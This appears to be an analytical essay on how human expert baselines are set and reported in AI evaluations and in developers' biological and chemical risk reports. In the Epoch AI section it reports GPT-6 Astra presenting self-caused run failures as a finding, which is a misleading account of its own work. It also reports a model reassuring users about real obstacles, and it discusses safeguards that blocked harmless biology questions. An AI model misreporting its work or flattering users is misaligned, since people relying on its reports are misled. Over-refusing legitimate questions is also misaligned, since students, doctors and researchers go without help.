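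The published interval captures most of the luck in which experts attempted each task, even though it treats their results as fixed and each task had only three experts. It was calculated by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, and because each task had its own experts, redrawing the tasks also redraws the experts. If experts vary as much as in the example above, this luck accounts for less than a third of the variance behind the interval, and adding tasks would narrow it more than adding experts.

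The interval doesn't account for errors that affect every task in the same way. If working through the coder slowed down all 24 people, or if the best researchers were too busy to take part, the results on every task would be biased in the model's favour, and redrawing the tasks would not reveal the bias.

Some baselines are the best of far more than three attempts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that AI agents trying to discover a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method in a recent human-written paper. Many ideas that researchers try fail and are never published, so published methods tend to be better than the average attempt. If this method was the best of 100 comparable attempts, it would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The result shows that the agents can't yet match a notable human discovery, but a typical researcher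 given the same problem and budget might not match it either.

### Peer reviews by well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper, compares one human review with one AI review at a time, so its human baseline doesn't benefit from picking the best of several reviews. The paper used 134 human reviews of 124 unpublished papers, ten of which had two reviewers. All came from rapidPeer, a service that gives university researchers feedback on drafts before journal submission.

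The reviewers, chosen by specialists in each field, had good reason to try hard, because the service paid them well and told them that good work would probably lead to more paid reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Former editors of major journals said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under the same written guidelines, without web access. In another version, it had a specially written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews without being told which was which.

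In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred it in 26 of 30 judgements.

The editors' choices are much better evidence than GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict. King and Worthington cite research showing that AI models can favour text by other AI models, and testing more pairs would not correct a preference that GPT-5.5 applies to all of them. If the 30 judgements were independent, the editors' 87% has a 95% interval of about 70% to 95%, and even the low end is a clear lead. The interval would be wider if several editors judged the same pairs.

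The phrase "at their best" in the title slightly overstates the human baseline. The reviewers worked under excellent conditions, but each AI review was compared only with whichever human review the paper had received. If AI and human reviews vary equally in quality and the editors' 87% is correct, an AI review would beat the best of three human reviews about 72% of the time. A tougher baseline like the one in *TasteVal* would therefore reduce the AI's lead but probably not eliminate it.

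King and Worthington also describe two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Whether graders reward length

Graders may prefer the AI reviews because they are more useful or because they cover more ground. The reviewers' instructions make it hard to tell which. rapidPeer asked them to be comprehensive, to make suggestions throughout the paper, to write at least one and a half to two pages, and not to dwell on whether the paper suited a particular journal. Being more thorough adds hours of work for a person but almost none for a model.

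The AI judge's method also rewards coverage. It first listed the topics that mattered for each paper, such as its figures and tables, and then compared the reviews on those topics. Fixing the list in advance helps stop reviews from gaining credit for irrelevant comments. But if an expert spends two pages on an error that ruins the main result and never mentions the figures, the review loses the comparison on that topic. An editor deciding whether to publish might still learn more from that review than from one with 20 sensible suggestions.

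The stronger the graders' preference for length, the more of the AI's lead it could explain. Suppose graders choose the longer of two equally good reviews 70% of the time, and the AI review is always longer. The AI would then win 70% of comparisons between equally good reviews. If the effects of length and quality add up on the log-odds scale, a standard way to model such choices, the AI's 87% win rate among editors would fall to about 74% at equal length, so a preference this strong would explain only part of the lead.

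According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their advantage when compared only with human reviews of similar length. This is fairly strong evidence against a pure length effect. If AI reviews are usually longer, the human reviews that match them in length are likely to come from the most diligent reviewers. The test may even be too strict, since a review that is longer because it found more real problems should get some credit for that.

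The AI also kept its lead when the human reviews were rewritten in its style. Rewriting changes only the wording, so this tests whether the judge simply favors AI prose. The judge might still give too much credit for many minor points, and asking editors to compare only the three most important criticisms in each review would test that better.

The error rates are another reason to doubt that the AI won by padding. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews, and the rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Padding a review with safe, obvious remarks could lower the rate that much without preventing any errors, since three errors among 30 claims is 10% and three among 90 is 3.3%. But Turner describes the result as a third as many incorrect claims. If that refers to the number of errors, padding can't explain it.

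King and Worthington acknowledge that none of these checks measures whether the reviews improved the papers. They could find out by randomly giving some authors the AI review and others the human one, then asking editors to compare the revised papers. In such a trial, a long list of minor suggestions would help the AI only if authors could use it to improve their papers.

### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

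Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

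Epoch AI marked the results against rubrics that list what it expects from an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to taking over the work.

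In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone who relied on that report could have drawn a false conclusion even if the rest of it was flawless. Models had a related weakness in *TasteVal*, where Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much results varied by chance. The strongest people in that study measured this variation.

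In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar outcome for the November round. None of the six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard, though two of the six lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

An employer's standard differs from a measured human score because it describes acceptable finished work, which no employee has to produce alone on the first attempt. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the forerunner of these tests, a researcher counted a task as complete only if the output was good enough to use. For an article-writing task, the researcher gave the model two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, because colleagues usually comment on people's drafts too.

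Requiring work to meet every item on a rubric can also fail most of a good employee's first drafts. If a task has 20 requirements and the employee meets each one 95% of the time, independently, only 36% of first drafts will meet all 20. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time will almost never meet them all.

The 100% mark is therefore closer to the assumed baselines for office tasks than to a score from real people. If new employees averaged 55% on their first attempts, Fable 5.1, at 65%, would be better than the average new employee but still not good enough to work unsupervised. Epoch AI could test how new employees score by having several of them, or contractors, do the same tasks under the same conditions and mixing their work with the models'.

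Epoch AI's choice of tasks lowers the score slightly. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Including it with a score of 100% would raise the average from 65% across 11 tasks to about 68% across 12. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what remains to be automated, but the score is then not a measure of Epoch AI's work as a whole.

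The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, uses a standard that falls between an employer's requirements and a measured human score. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out.

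That percentage should also be compared with what a second human freelancer would score. A freelancer as skilled as the first would do better on about half the projects if there were no ties. Equal skill would therefore give a score of about 50%, or somewhat more if evaluators often judged the two results equally good. Fable 5 is still far below that, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

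### The three evaluations side by side

| | *TasteVal* | King and Worthington | Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | average of $119 an hour | good pay and the prospect of more work | nobody recruited for a full human score |
| Time and effort | median of 67 hours, after 4 to 16 hours of reading | a comprehensive review of at least 1.5 to 2 pages | standard for finished staff work |
| Grader | measurement on hidden data | GPT-5.5, with former editors judging a sample | people, using Epoch AI's rubrics |
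| Number to beat | best of about three attempts | one review | every requirement |
| Result | Opus 5.5 ahead by a factor of 2.3 in efficiency | AI preferred in all pairs by GPT-5.5 and in 26 of 30 judgements by editors | no model met the standard |

Paying the experts more would not resolve the remaining doubts about the first two studies. *TasteVal* used few tasks and an unfamiliar way of working, and the doubts about the peer-review study concern what its graders valued.

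The comparison also depends on the kind of work. *TasteVal* gives people and models a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which real research rarely provides. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts in that comparison still had the scores, and only new human attempts without them could show whether their performance would fall as much.

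## Expert baselines in developers' reports on biological and chemical risk

AI developers publish a report, usually called a system card, with most major models. It gives the results of safety tests and describes the developer's safeguards. In the sections on biological and chemical weapons, developers often treat a score above an expert baseline as evidence that the model needs stricter safeguards, such as refusing more questions about biology.

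OpenAI rates a model High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Anthropic's CB-1 level is similar and covers known weapons, while its higher CB-2 level covers novel weapons that would normally take very rare expertise. Reflection, whose Beam model anyone can download, rates a model by how much risk it adds beyond that from comparable open models.

### Expert scores in three recent reports

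The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the second score counts every refusal as correct.

| Model | Test | Experts | Expert score used | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31%, about the 80th percentile | 55.8% or 63.1% |
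| GPT-6 Astra | correcting published lab procedures | 19 | 54%, 80th percentile | 41.4% or 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | practical laboratory knowledge | not stated | 80%, panel's combined answer | 63.3% or 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | correcting unpublished lab procedures | 12 | 36.4%, 80th percentile | 48.4% or 63.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | virology troubleshooting | not stated | 22.1%, mean | 58% |
| Mythos 5.1 | designing RNA sequences | 57 | 75th percentile and top participant | above the 75th percentile |
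| Beam | molecular biology | not stated | 33%, above the median | 48.5% |
| Beam | rare biological knowledge | not stated | 14%, above the mean | 37.9% |
| Beam | virology, text questions only | not stated | 21.1%, kind of average not stated | 52% |
| Beam | laboratory work with human pathogens | not stated | 31%, above the median | 61% |

None of the reports states how much the experts were paid or which tools they could use. The only time limit given is for the RNA task, where people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. For the other tests, readers can't tell whether experts scored so low because the questions were very hard or because they had little time or reason to try.

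The people who did the RNA task probably had a good reason to do well, because the task was apparently part of a hiring process. Anthropic calls them candidates, and they came from the US job market for machine learning in biology.

### How the choice of statistic changes the verdict

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same virology baseline, but Anthropic sets its alarm level at the experts' mean score and OpenAI sets its at about the experts' 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's level but not OpenAI's.

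At least one real model was probably in this range. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist on this test. It would have triggered an alarm set at the median but not one set at the 80th percentile. The leading models now score far above both levels, so the choice between them no longer matters much for this test, but it did when models were first approaching expert level, which is when an alarm is most useful.

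Luck can inflate a high percentile, as it does the best of several attempts, but it doesn't bias the mean. If the virologists' scores follow a bell curve, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each expert answered only 20 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points. Without that luck, the 80th percentile would be about 27.5% instead of 31%.

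On the RNA task, a model reaches Anthropic's higher alarm level if its average score over eight attempts beats the top participant's score. With 57 participants, that top score is likely to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the human mean. On the prediction part of the task, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the top participant. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the job market, which is a looser standard than its alarm level.

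The clearest case of a changed verdict is OpenAI's 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. This appears to be the test for which the o1 card gave both a median of 57% and a panel score of 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.3%), which is again above the median and below the panel score.

Refusals complicate the comparison. The gap between Astra's two scores equals 16 questions that it refused or didn't fully answer. Depending on how it would have done on those 16, its score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%:

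| Assumption about the 16 questions | Score | Against the median of 57% | Against the panel's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 63.3% | above | below |
| Random guesses among four options | 70% | above | below |
| As accurate as on the other 44 | 86.4% | above | above |
| All right | 90% | above | above |

OpenAI uses the last row as a cautious upper bound and counts the test as passed. Astra needed ten of the 16 to tie with the panel, and would probably have got them given its accuracy on the rest. Instead of relying on an assumption, OpenAI could have tested a version of the model without refusal training, as it did for its higher risk level and as Anthropic did for several of its tests.

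Astra is above the alarm level on two of OpenAI's four tests if refusals count as wrong, and on three if they count as right. OpenAI placed the model in the High category as a precaution and doesn't state how many tests a model must pass, so the scoring of refusals changed the result of one test but may not have affected the model's classification.

### Experts who answer only questions in their own field

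A virologist may know little about bacteria, so some evaluators tailor each expert's questions to that person's specialty. In Beam's molecular biology and pathogen comparisons, the experts answered tailored sets, while Beam answered all 200 molecular biology questions and all 100 pathogen questions. Tailoring usually raises the experts' scores, but people and models then take different tests.

Suppose half of a test is about viruses and half about bacteria. Ten virologists each get 40% of the virus questions right, and two bacteriologists each get 20% of the bacteria questions right. Each expert gets 10% on the other field's questions. A model gets 35% on viruses and 45% on bacteria, or 40% overall.

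| Comparison | Experts | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on their own field, model on everything | 36.7% | 40% | 3.3 points |
| Model reweighted to the experts' mix of questions | 36.7% | 36.7% | none |
| Specialists in each field, both fields weighted equally | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Everyone on everything | 23.3% | 40% | 16.7 points |

The first comparison is the least useful, because its result depends partly on how many specialists of each kind the evaluator happened to recruit. The second compares the model with the recruits on the questions they answered. The third compares it with a team that has a specialist for every question, and the last with individuals working alone across the whole subject.

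A person planning serious harm might need knowledge from several fields, so a model's breadth is part of the risk. But readers can't tell from the averages that this model is worse than virologists at virology. Publishing scores for each field would let readers see this and make whichever comparison they need.

### What a gap of 30 points shows

Beam scored 52% and 61%, about 30 points above the expert figures of 21.1% and 31%. SecureBio, the test's developer, reports that 31% is above the experts' median, so Beam's 61% is more than 30 points above that median.

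The scoring rule makes such gaps look larger than the underlying difference in knowledge. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true statements and no false ones. Suppose every question has six statements and mistakes on them are independent. Someone who judges 77% of statements correctly gets 0.77⁶, or about 21%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 90% correctly gets about 53%. A 13-point gap on individual statements can thus produce a gap of more than 30 points on whole questions. The rule is reasonable, since one mistake can ruin an experiment, but Beam's score doesn't show that it knows more than twice as much as a virologist.

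An expert score can also be low because the questions are about things few experts know. SecureBio says its test of rare biological knowledge covers what only a handful of specialists in the world know. Most biologists with doctorates will do badly on it however well an evaluator pays them, so scoring above 14% is weak evidence that a model matches the relevant specialist.

Even so, chance can't explain Beam's lead in virology, because its score on the 107 questions has a standard error of about five points. The results are good evidence that Beam answers written questions about laboratory work better than typical specialists did under the conditions of these tests. Better conditions might have narrowed the gap, but readers can't tell by how much without knowing the conditions the specialists worked under.

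The gap is also a poor way to tell models apart. All 13 open models that Reflection tested were above the expert figure on the pathogen test, and the lowest scored 48.3%. Epoch AI also found that on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, models went from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Laboratory work depends on equipment, manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. People learn much of this by practice, so a model can explain why an experiment failed without enabling a beginner to carry it out. Cai reports that researchers have validated AI-generated procedures in laboratories, but a procedure that works for trained scientists may still be beyond a novice.

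Reflection ran a small, planning-only trial with 20 novices who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, with no other sources. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted requirements.

Both models had beaten the expert baselines on the virology and pathogen tests by about 30 points, yet 17 of the 20 participants using them scored zero. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

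This contrast has several possible explanations. The participants may not have known what to ask, or may not have recognised good advice. The models may also have refused to help. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small to support this. If nobody out of ten gets a high score with Beam, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, and even one success in ten could matter a great deal when the concern is a rare, determined person. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped, and no group of experts to show what a good score would be after five hours.

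### Decisions after models pass the expert scores

Once every new model outscores the experts, developers need other evidence to decide on safeguards. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful range. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and did not apply CB-2 to Mythos 5.1 despite the model's results on the RNA task. An outside review by MCNAIR identifies that task, added in May 2026, as the newest automated test for the CB-2 level.

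Anthropic relied mainly on experts who worked with the model. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The biologists also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it reassured users about real obstacles. No multiple-choice test would have revealed these weaknesses, which are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace scarce expertise.

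Another exercise compared specialists with generalists when both had AI. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the other teams' work. This is a more direct test of whether AI can replace specialist knowledge, but five teams are too few to support a conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had outscored the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

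When a developer relies on judgement, outsiders can't tell what result would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's later choice not to apply CB-2 to Mythos 5.2, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. An expert baseline at least provides a clear number, though it may be the wrong one.

Reflection's approach makes the expert scores almost irrelevant. It rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, its term for no material increase over comparable open models. One more model may add little risk if similar ones are already available, but each developer can exceed the previous best score by a small amount and call the difference immaterial. Ten such steps of two points each would raise the best score by 20 points without any developer reporting a material increase.

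### The costs of a false or late alarm

If experts score too low because they were rushed or poorly paid, a model will outscore them sooner than it should, and the developer may restrict a safe model. Harmless questions from people such as students, doctors and vaccine researchers then go unanswered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos version.

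If the expert score is too high, models trigger the alarm later than they should. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's test of rare knowledge, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. At that pace, if the alarm level were set nine points too high, one flagship release would go unflagged. Anthropic's and OpenAI's alarm levels on the virology test also differ by nine points.

The case for caution is that a late alarm could cost far more than a false one. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of restricting a safe model and D the harm from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if

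p > F / (F + D).

If D is 100 times F, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the agent could give the kind of help that category describes.

This is a good argument for a low alarm level, but it doesn't justify a badly measured expert baseline. Suppose well-supported experts would score 45%, but hurried ones score 31%. A developer who measures the 45% can still set the alarm at 31%, and everyone will know that the safety margin is 14 points. A developer who measures only the 31% has the same alarm level but doesn't know how large the margin is, and may cancel it by raising the level, for example to a top percentile of expert scores to avoid false alarms. Repeated claims that models exceed experts, followed by little visible harm, could also lead people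 to ignore a correct warning.

One of the two mistakes is also easier for a developer to correct. Anthropic could loosen its safeguards after finding that they blocked too much. But a developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model, and McCaslin and colleagues note that decisions to release models this way are often irreversible. A late alarm is therefore most harmful for open models like Beam, whose risk rating depended least on the expert scores.

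## How to design and report a fairer expert baseline

Many of the problems described so far begin before anyone takes the test, and readers often can't detect them from the published score. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Forty-nine included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. For a fair comparison, an evaluator has to decide on the claim, participants, conditions, answer key and analysis, in roughly that order.

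### The claim and the people

The evaluator should first write down the claim that the baseline will support, because its wording settles several later choices. Suppose the claim is that "the model answers questions about drug interactions better than a typical hospital pharmacist who has the usual references". The model's score should then be compared with the pharmacists' mean or median, and the pharmacists should be allowed to use those references during the test. Publishing a dated plan before the test also makes it harder for the evaluator to pick the most flattering statistic afterwards.

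Job titles and years of practice are easy to check but are weak evidence of skill, so many evaluators add a screening test. Screening can change which claim the baseline supports. If experts' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the evaluator keeps the better half on a ten-question screening test, the baseline rises by about nine points. The higher baseline is fine for a claim about strong experts but unfair for one about typical experts. If the aim is only to exclude people who don't know the field, a low pass mark is enough.

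Recruiting experts from several employers costs more than recruiting from one, but it gives a more varied sample, because colleagues often share training and habits. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities, warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent the doctors who will use the product.

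### How many experts and how many questions

Suppose n experts and a model all answer the same m questions. The gap between the model's score and the experts' mean varies by chance for three reasons, and its variance is approximately

a²/n + b²/m + c²/(nm).

Here a is the standard deviation of the experts' true scores, b is how much the gap varies from question to question, and c is the remaining unpredictability in which expert gets which question right. If experts average 60% on a test and the model answers each question once, plausible values are a = 15, b = 45 and c = 39 percentage points.

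With 10 experts and 100 questions, the variance is 22.5 + 20.3 + 1.5 = 44.3. Its square root is 6.7, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 13 points on either side of the measured gap.

| | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | ±13.0 | ±10.4 |
| 40 experts | ±10.0 | ±6.4 |

A ten-point lead over 10 experts is therefore compatible with a tie, and the same lead over 40 experts is still borderline. On a 100-question test, adding more experts can't narrow the interval below about ±8.8 points, because the choice of questions still adds random error.

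Not every expert has to answer every question. If 40 experts each answer a different random quarter of the 400 questions, with ten answers to every question, the interval is ±6.5. That is almost as narrow as if all 40 answered all 400, and it takes a quarter of the answering time.

The value of b is large because people and models often find different questions hard. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, estimated how hard 22 models found each question in GPQA Diamond. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, though some of those labels may be wrong.

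NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the population of similar questions. For a claim about the 100 questions alone, the b term disappears if the model's score is averaged over many runs. The interval is then about ±9.6 with 10 experts and ±4.8 with 40. Most published claims are about a skill, such as diagnosing patients, so they need the wider interval.

Radiology researchers have planned studies this way for years. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses data from five radiologists and 114 patients to plan a comparison of two kinds of scan. A study would need 170 patients with six radiologists, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz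 recommend at least four readers for any claim that extends beyond the readers in the study. An evaluator who can afford only two or three experts should present the result as a comparison with those particular people.

### Pilot, pay and tools

A pilot shows whether experts understand the questions and how long they need. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* ran a 28-case pilot to train readers on the viewing software and to check the paperwork, the timing and the clarity of the questions. None of those cases appeared in the main study. A pilot with a handful of experts costs a few thousand dollars and can reveal problems like the unfamiliar procedure that led to many rejected proposals in *TasteVal*.

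The safest simple pay scheme is an hourly rate equal to what the experts could earn elsewhere, plus a bonus for each correct answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb. Only five of the papers discussed how researchers explained the scheme to participants. A bonus may not change people's behaviour if they misunderstand it, so the practice session should include a question or two about the pay rules.

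Some researchers also use the Brier score to reward experts for reporting their confidence honestly. For example, an expert who gives a probability f that their answer is right could earn $5 × (1 − (1 − f)²) if it is, or $5 × (1 − f²) if it isn't. Their expected pay is highest when f is their true chance of being right, so they have no financial reason to hide that they are guessing.

But this formula doesn't always reward effort. Someone guessing among four options expects to earn $4.06, while someone who has worked hard enough to be 50% sure expects only $3.75. Adding $10 for each correct answer fixes this by raising the expected totals to $6.56 and $8.75.

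Long tasks also need a rule for quitting. METR's bonuses gave people a reason to leave a hard task and try another. Giving each person a fixed set of tasks removes that incentive. An evaluator can also pay quitters for the hours they worked, plus a small fee for explaining why they stopped and estimating how much more time they would have needed. This costs little and discourages people from pretending to work.

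Experts should have the tools they normally use, including reference works, software and, if the claim is about ordinary practice, colleagues. The main drawback is the supervision this requires. If the answers are online, the evaluator has to block those pages or write new questions. Enforcing a ban on AI tools may require screen recordings, which some experts will dislike. If most people in the field already use AI at work, the evaluator may need two groups, one with AI and one without, because a single group can't represent both unaided experts and current practice.

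### Several time limits and a record of every attempt

A single time limit can decide whether people or models score higher, as it did on RE-Bench. The evaluator can instead score the experts after 5, 15 and 30 minutes per question. If they are still improving when time runs out, the last score may underestimate what they can do.

Asking for a provisional answer at each point adds only a few seconds per question, but people who know they have 30 minutes may not take the five-minute answer seriously. To encourage them to do so, the evaluator can pay the bonus on one of the three answers, chosen at random. The bonus then has to be larger, because this makes improving the final answer less rewarding. Even then, the five-minute score only approximates performance under a strict five-minute limit, because someone with that limit would plan their work differently.

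The evaluator should log every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the time spent, the reason it ended and the last answer. Evaluators need these records to correct for censored times, which occur when an attempt ends before the task is finished. The records are easy to store during the study but may be impossible to reconstruct afterward.

### An answer key that neither side controls

An outcome-based key is the best choice wherever one exists, even if finding the proof or measurement takes longer than asking a panel. For the remaining questions, several specialists should write their answers separately before discussing them. These first answers show how much the specialists disagreed, which a discussion can hide.

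The people who write the answer key or settle disputes about it should not be baseliners. The FDA recommends the same separation in its radiology guidance. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, a study of software that assesses skeletal maturity, the three test readers had no part in setting the consensus key and could not see it.

Keeping baseliners, key writers and judges separate is hard in a small field. If only 30 people in the world know a subject, a study with 15 baseliners, three key writers and two judges needs two-thirds of them. Leave-one-out scoring is then a reasonable fallback, as long as the evaluator marks the model against the same reduced keys.

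Some questions will remain in dispute. Deleting them can leave a test with a higher share of common misconceptions, so it is better to report them as a separate set. The evaluator can then recalculate the gap twice, first with every disputed question decided in the model's favour and then with every one decided in the experts' favour. If eight of 100 questions are in dispute and the model leads by 12 marks on the other 92, it stays ahead either way, but a lead of five marks might disappear.

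Experts and models should also have the same chance to challenge the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on ten questions of a 100-question, two-choice test. The model gives the true answer to six of those ten, while each expert has a 40% chance of giving the true answer to each one. The model's true lead on these questions is two points.

If the evaluator corrects only the six keys that the model's answers contradict, the model gets all ten marks, six for true answers and four for matching the remaining wrong keys. The experts average 4.8, so the model's lead grows to 5.2 points. With ten experts, at least one will almost certainly have given the true answer to each of the other four questions, so reviewing the experts' challenges too would restore the two-point lead.

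The reviewers should see each proposed answer without knowing its source, and with explanations cut to the same length, since models can easily write long, persuasive objections. They should also check a random sample of the questions where everyone agrees with the key, because reviewing only disputed questions would miss the mistakes that experts and models share.

### Comparing like with like

People and models need to answer the same questions in the same format. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its biology and chemistry tests, so *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published ones. The model scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But for the virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while the model had to pick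 only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, which favours the model.

The format also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version of the virology test, but on the harder one o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Evaluations should compare a typical individual expert's score with the model's average over single runs, a panel's vote with a vote among the same number of runs, and the best of several experts with the best of several runs. Voting may help a model less than it helps people, because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. The comparison should include this effect because it is a real difference between models and panels.

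The last step is to calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the experts and the questions. A common mistake is to treat every answer as independent. If ten experts each answer 100 questions and average 60%, treating the 1,000 answers as independent makes that average seem accurate to within three points. If difficulty varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correct figure is about 11. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that assuming independence can give a variance that is far too small when raters differ from one another.

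*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a better method that needs only a short program:

1. Draw ten experts at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 questions from the 100 in the same way.
3. Keep the answers where the chosen experts and questions meet. An expert drawn twice and a question drawn three times contribute the same answer six times.
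4. Calculate the gap between the model and the experts on this sample.
5. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

According to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. The error is often small. In the example with 10 experts and 100 questions, the method's expected variance is within 1% of the correct value.

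Resampling can't make up for having very few people in a study. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise their judgements of what people believe, compared 18 models with three human evaluators. Its intervals come from resampling the stories behind the questions but not the people, so, as the paper acknowledges, they don't cover variation in a broader human population.

### What STREAM requires

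STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has three criteria for human baselines in tests of biological and chemical risk. Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | how the evaluator found them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
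| Human statistics | a suitable summary, such as the mean | a measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Human elicitation | time allowed and resources available | how the evaluator motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

The developer has to include these details in its own report even if another organisation ran the baseline. This would supply much of the information missing from the recent reports on GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Beam. None of the three specifies which tools the experts could use, so none would meet even the minimum for elicitation.

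A developer without a baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues expect two kinds of valid reason. A baseline may be infeasible, for example because the task involves prohibited substances, or uninformative, for example because weaker models already far outperform experts. For full credit, a developer that cites cost as its reason might give a rough estimate of it.

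STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could give three unpaid postdocs ten minutes each, disclose this and still get full credit for elicitation. None of the three criteria covers whether the baseliners helped write the answer key. The standard lets readers spot a poor baseline only if they know what a good one looks like.

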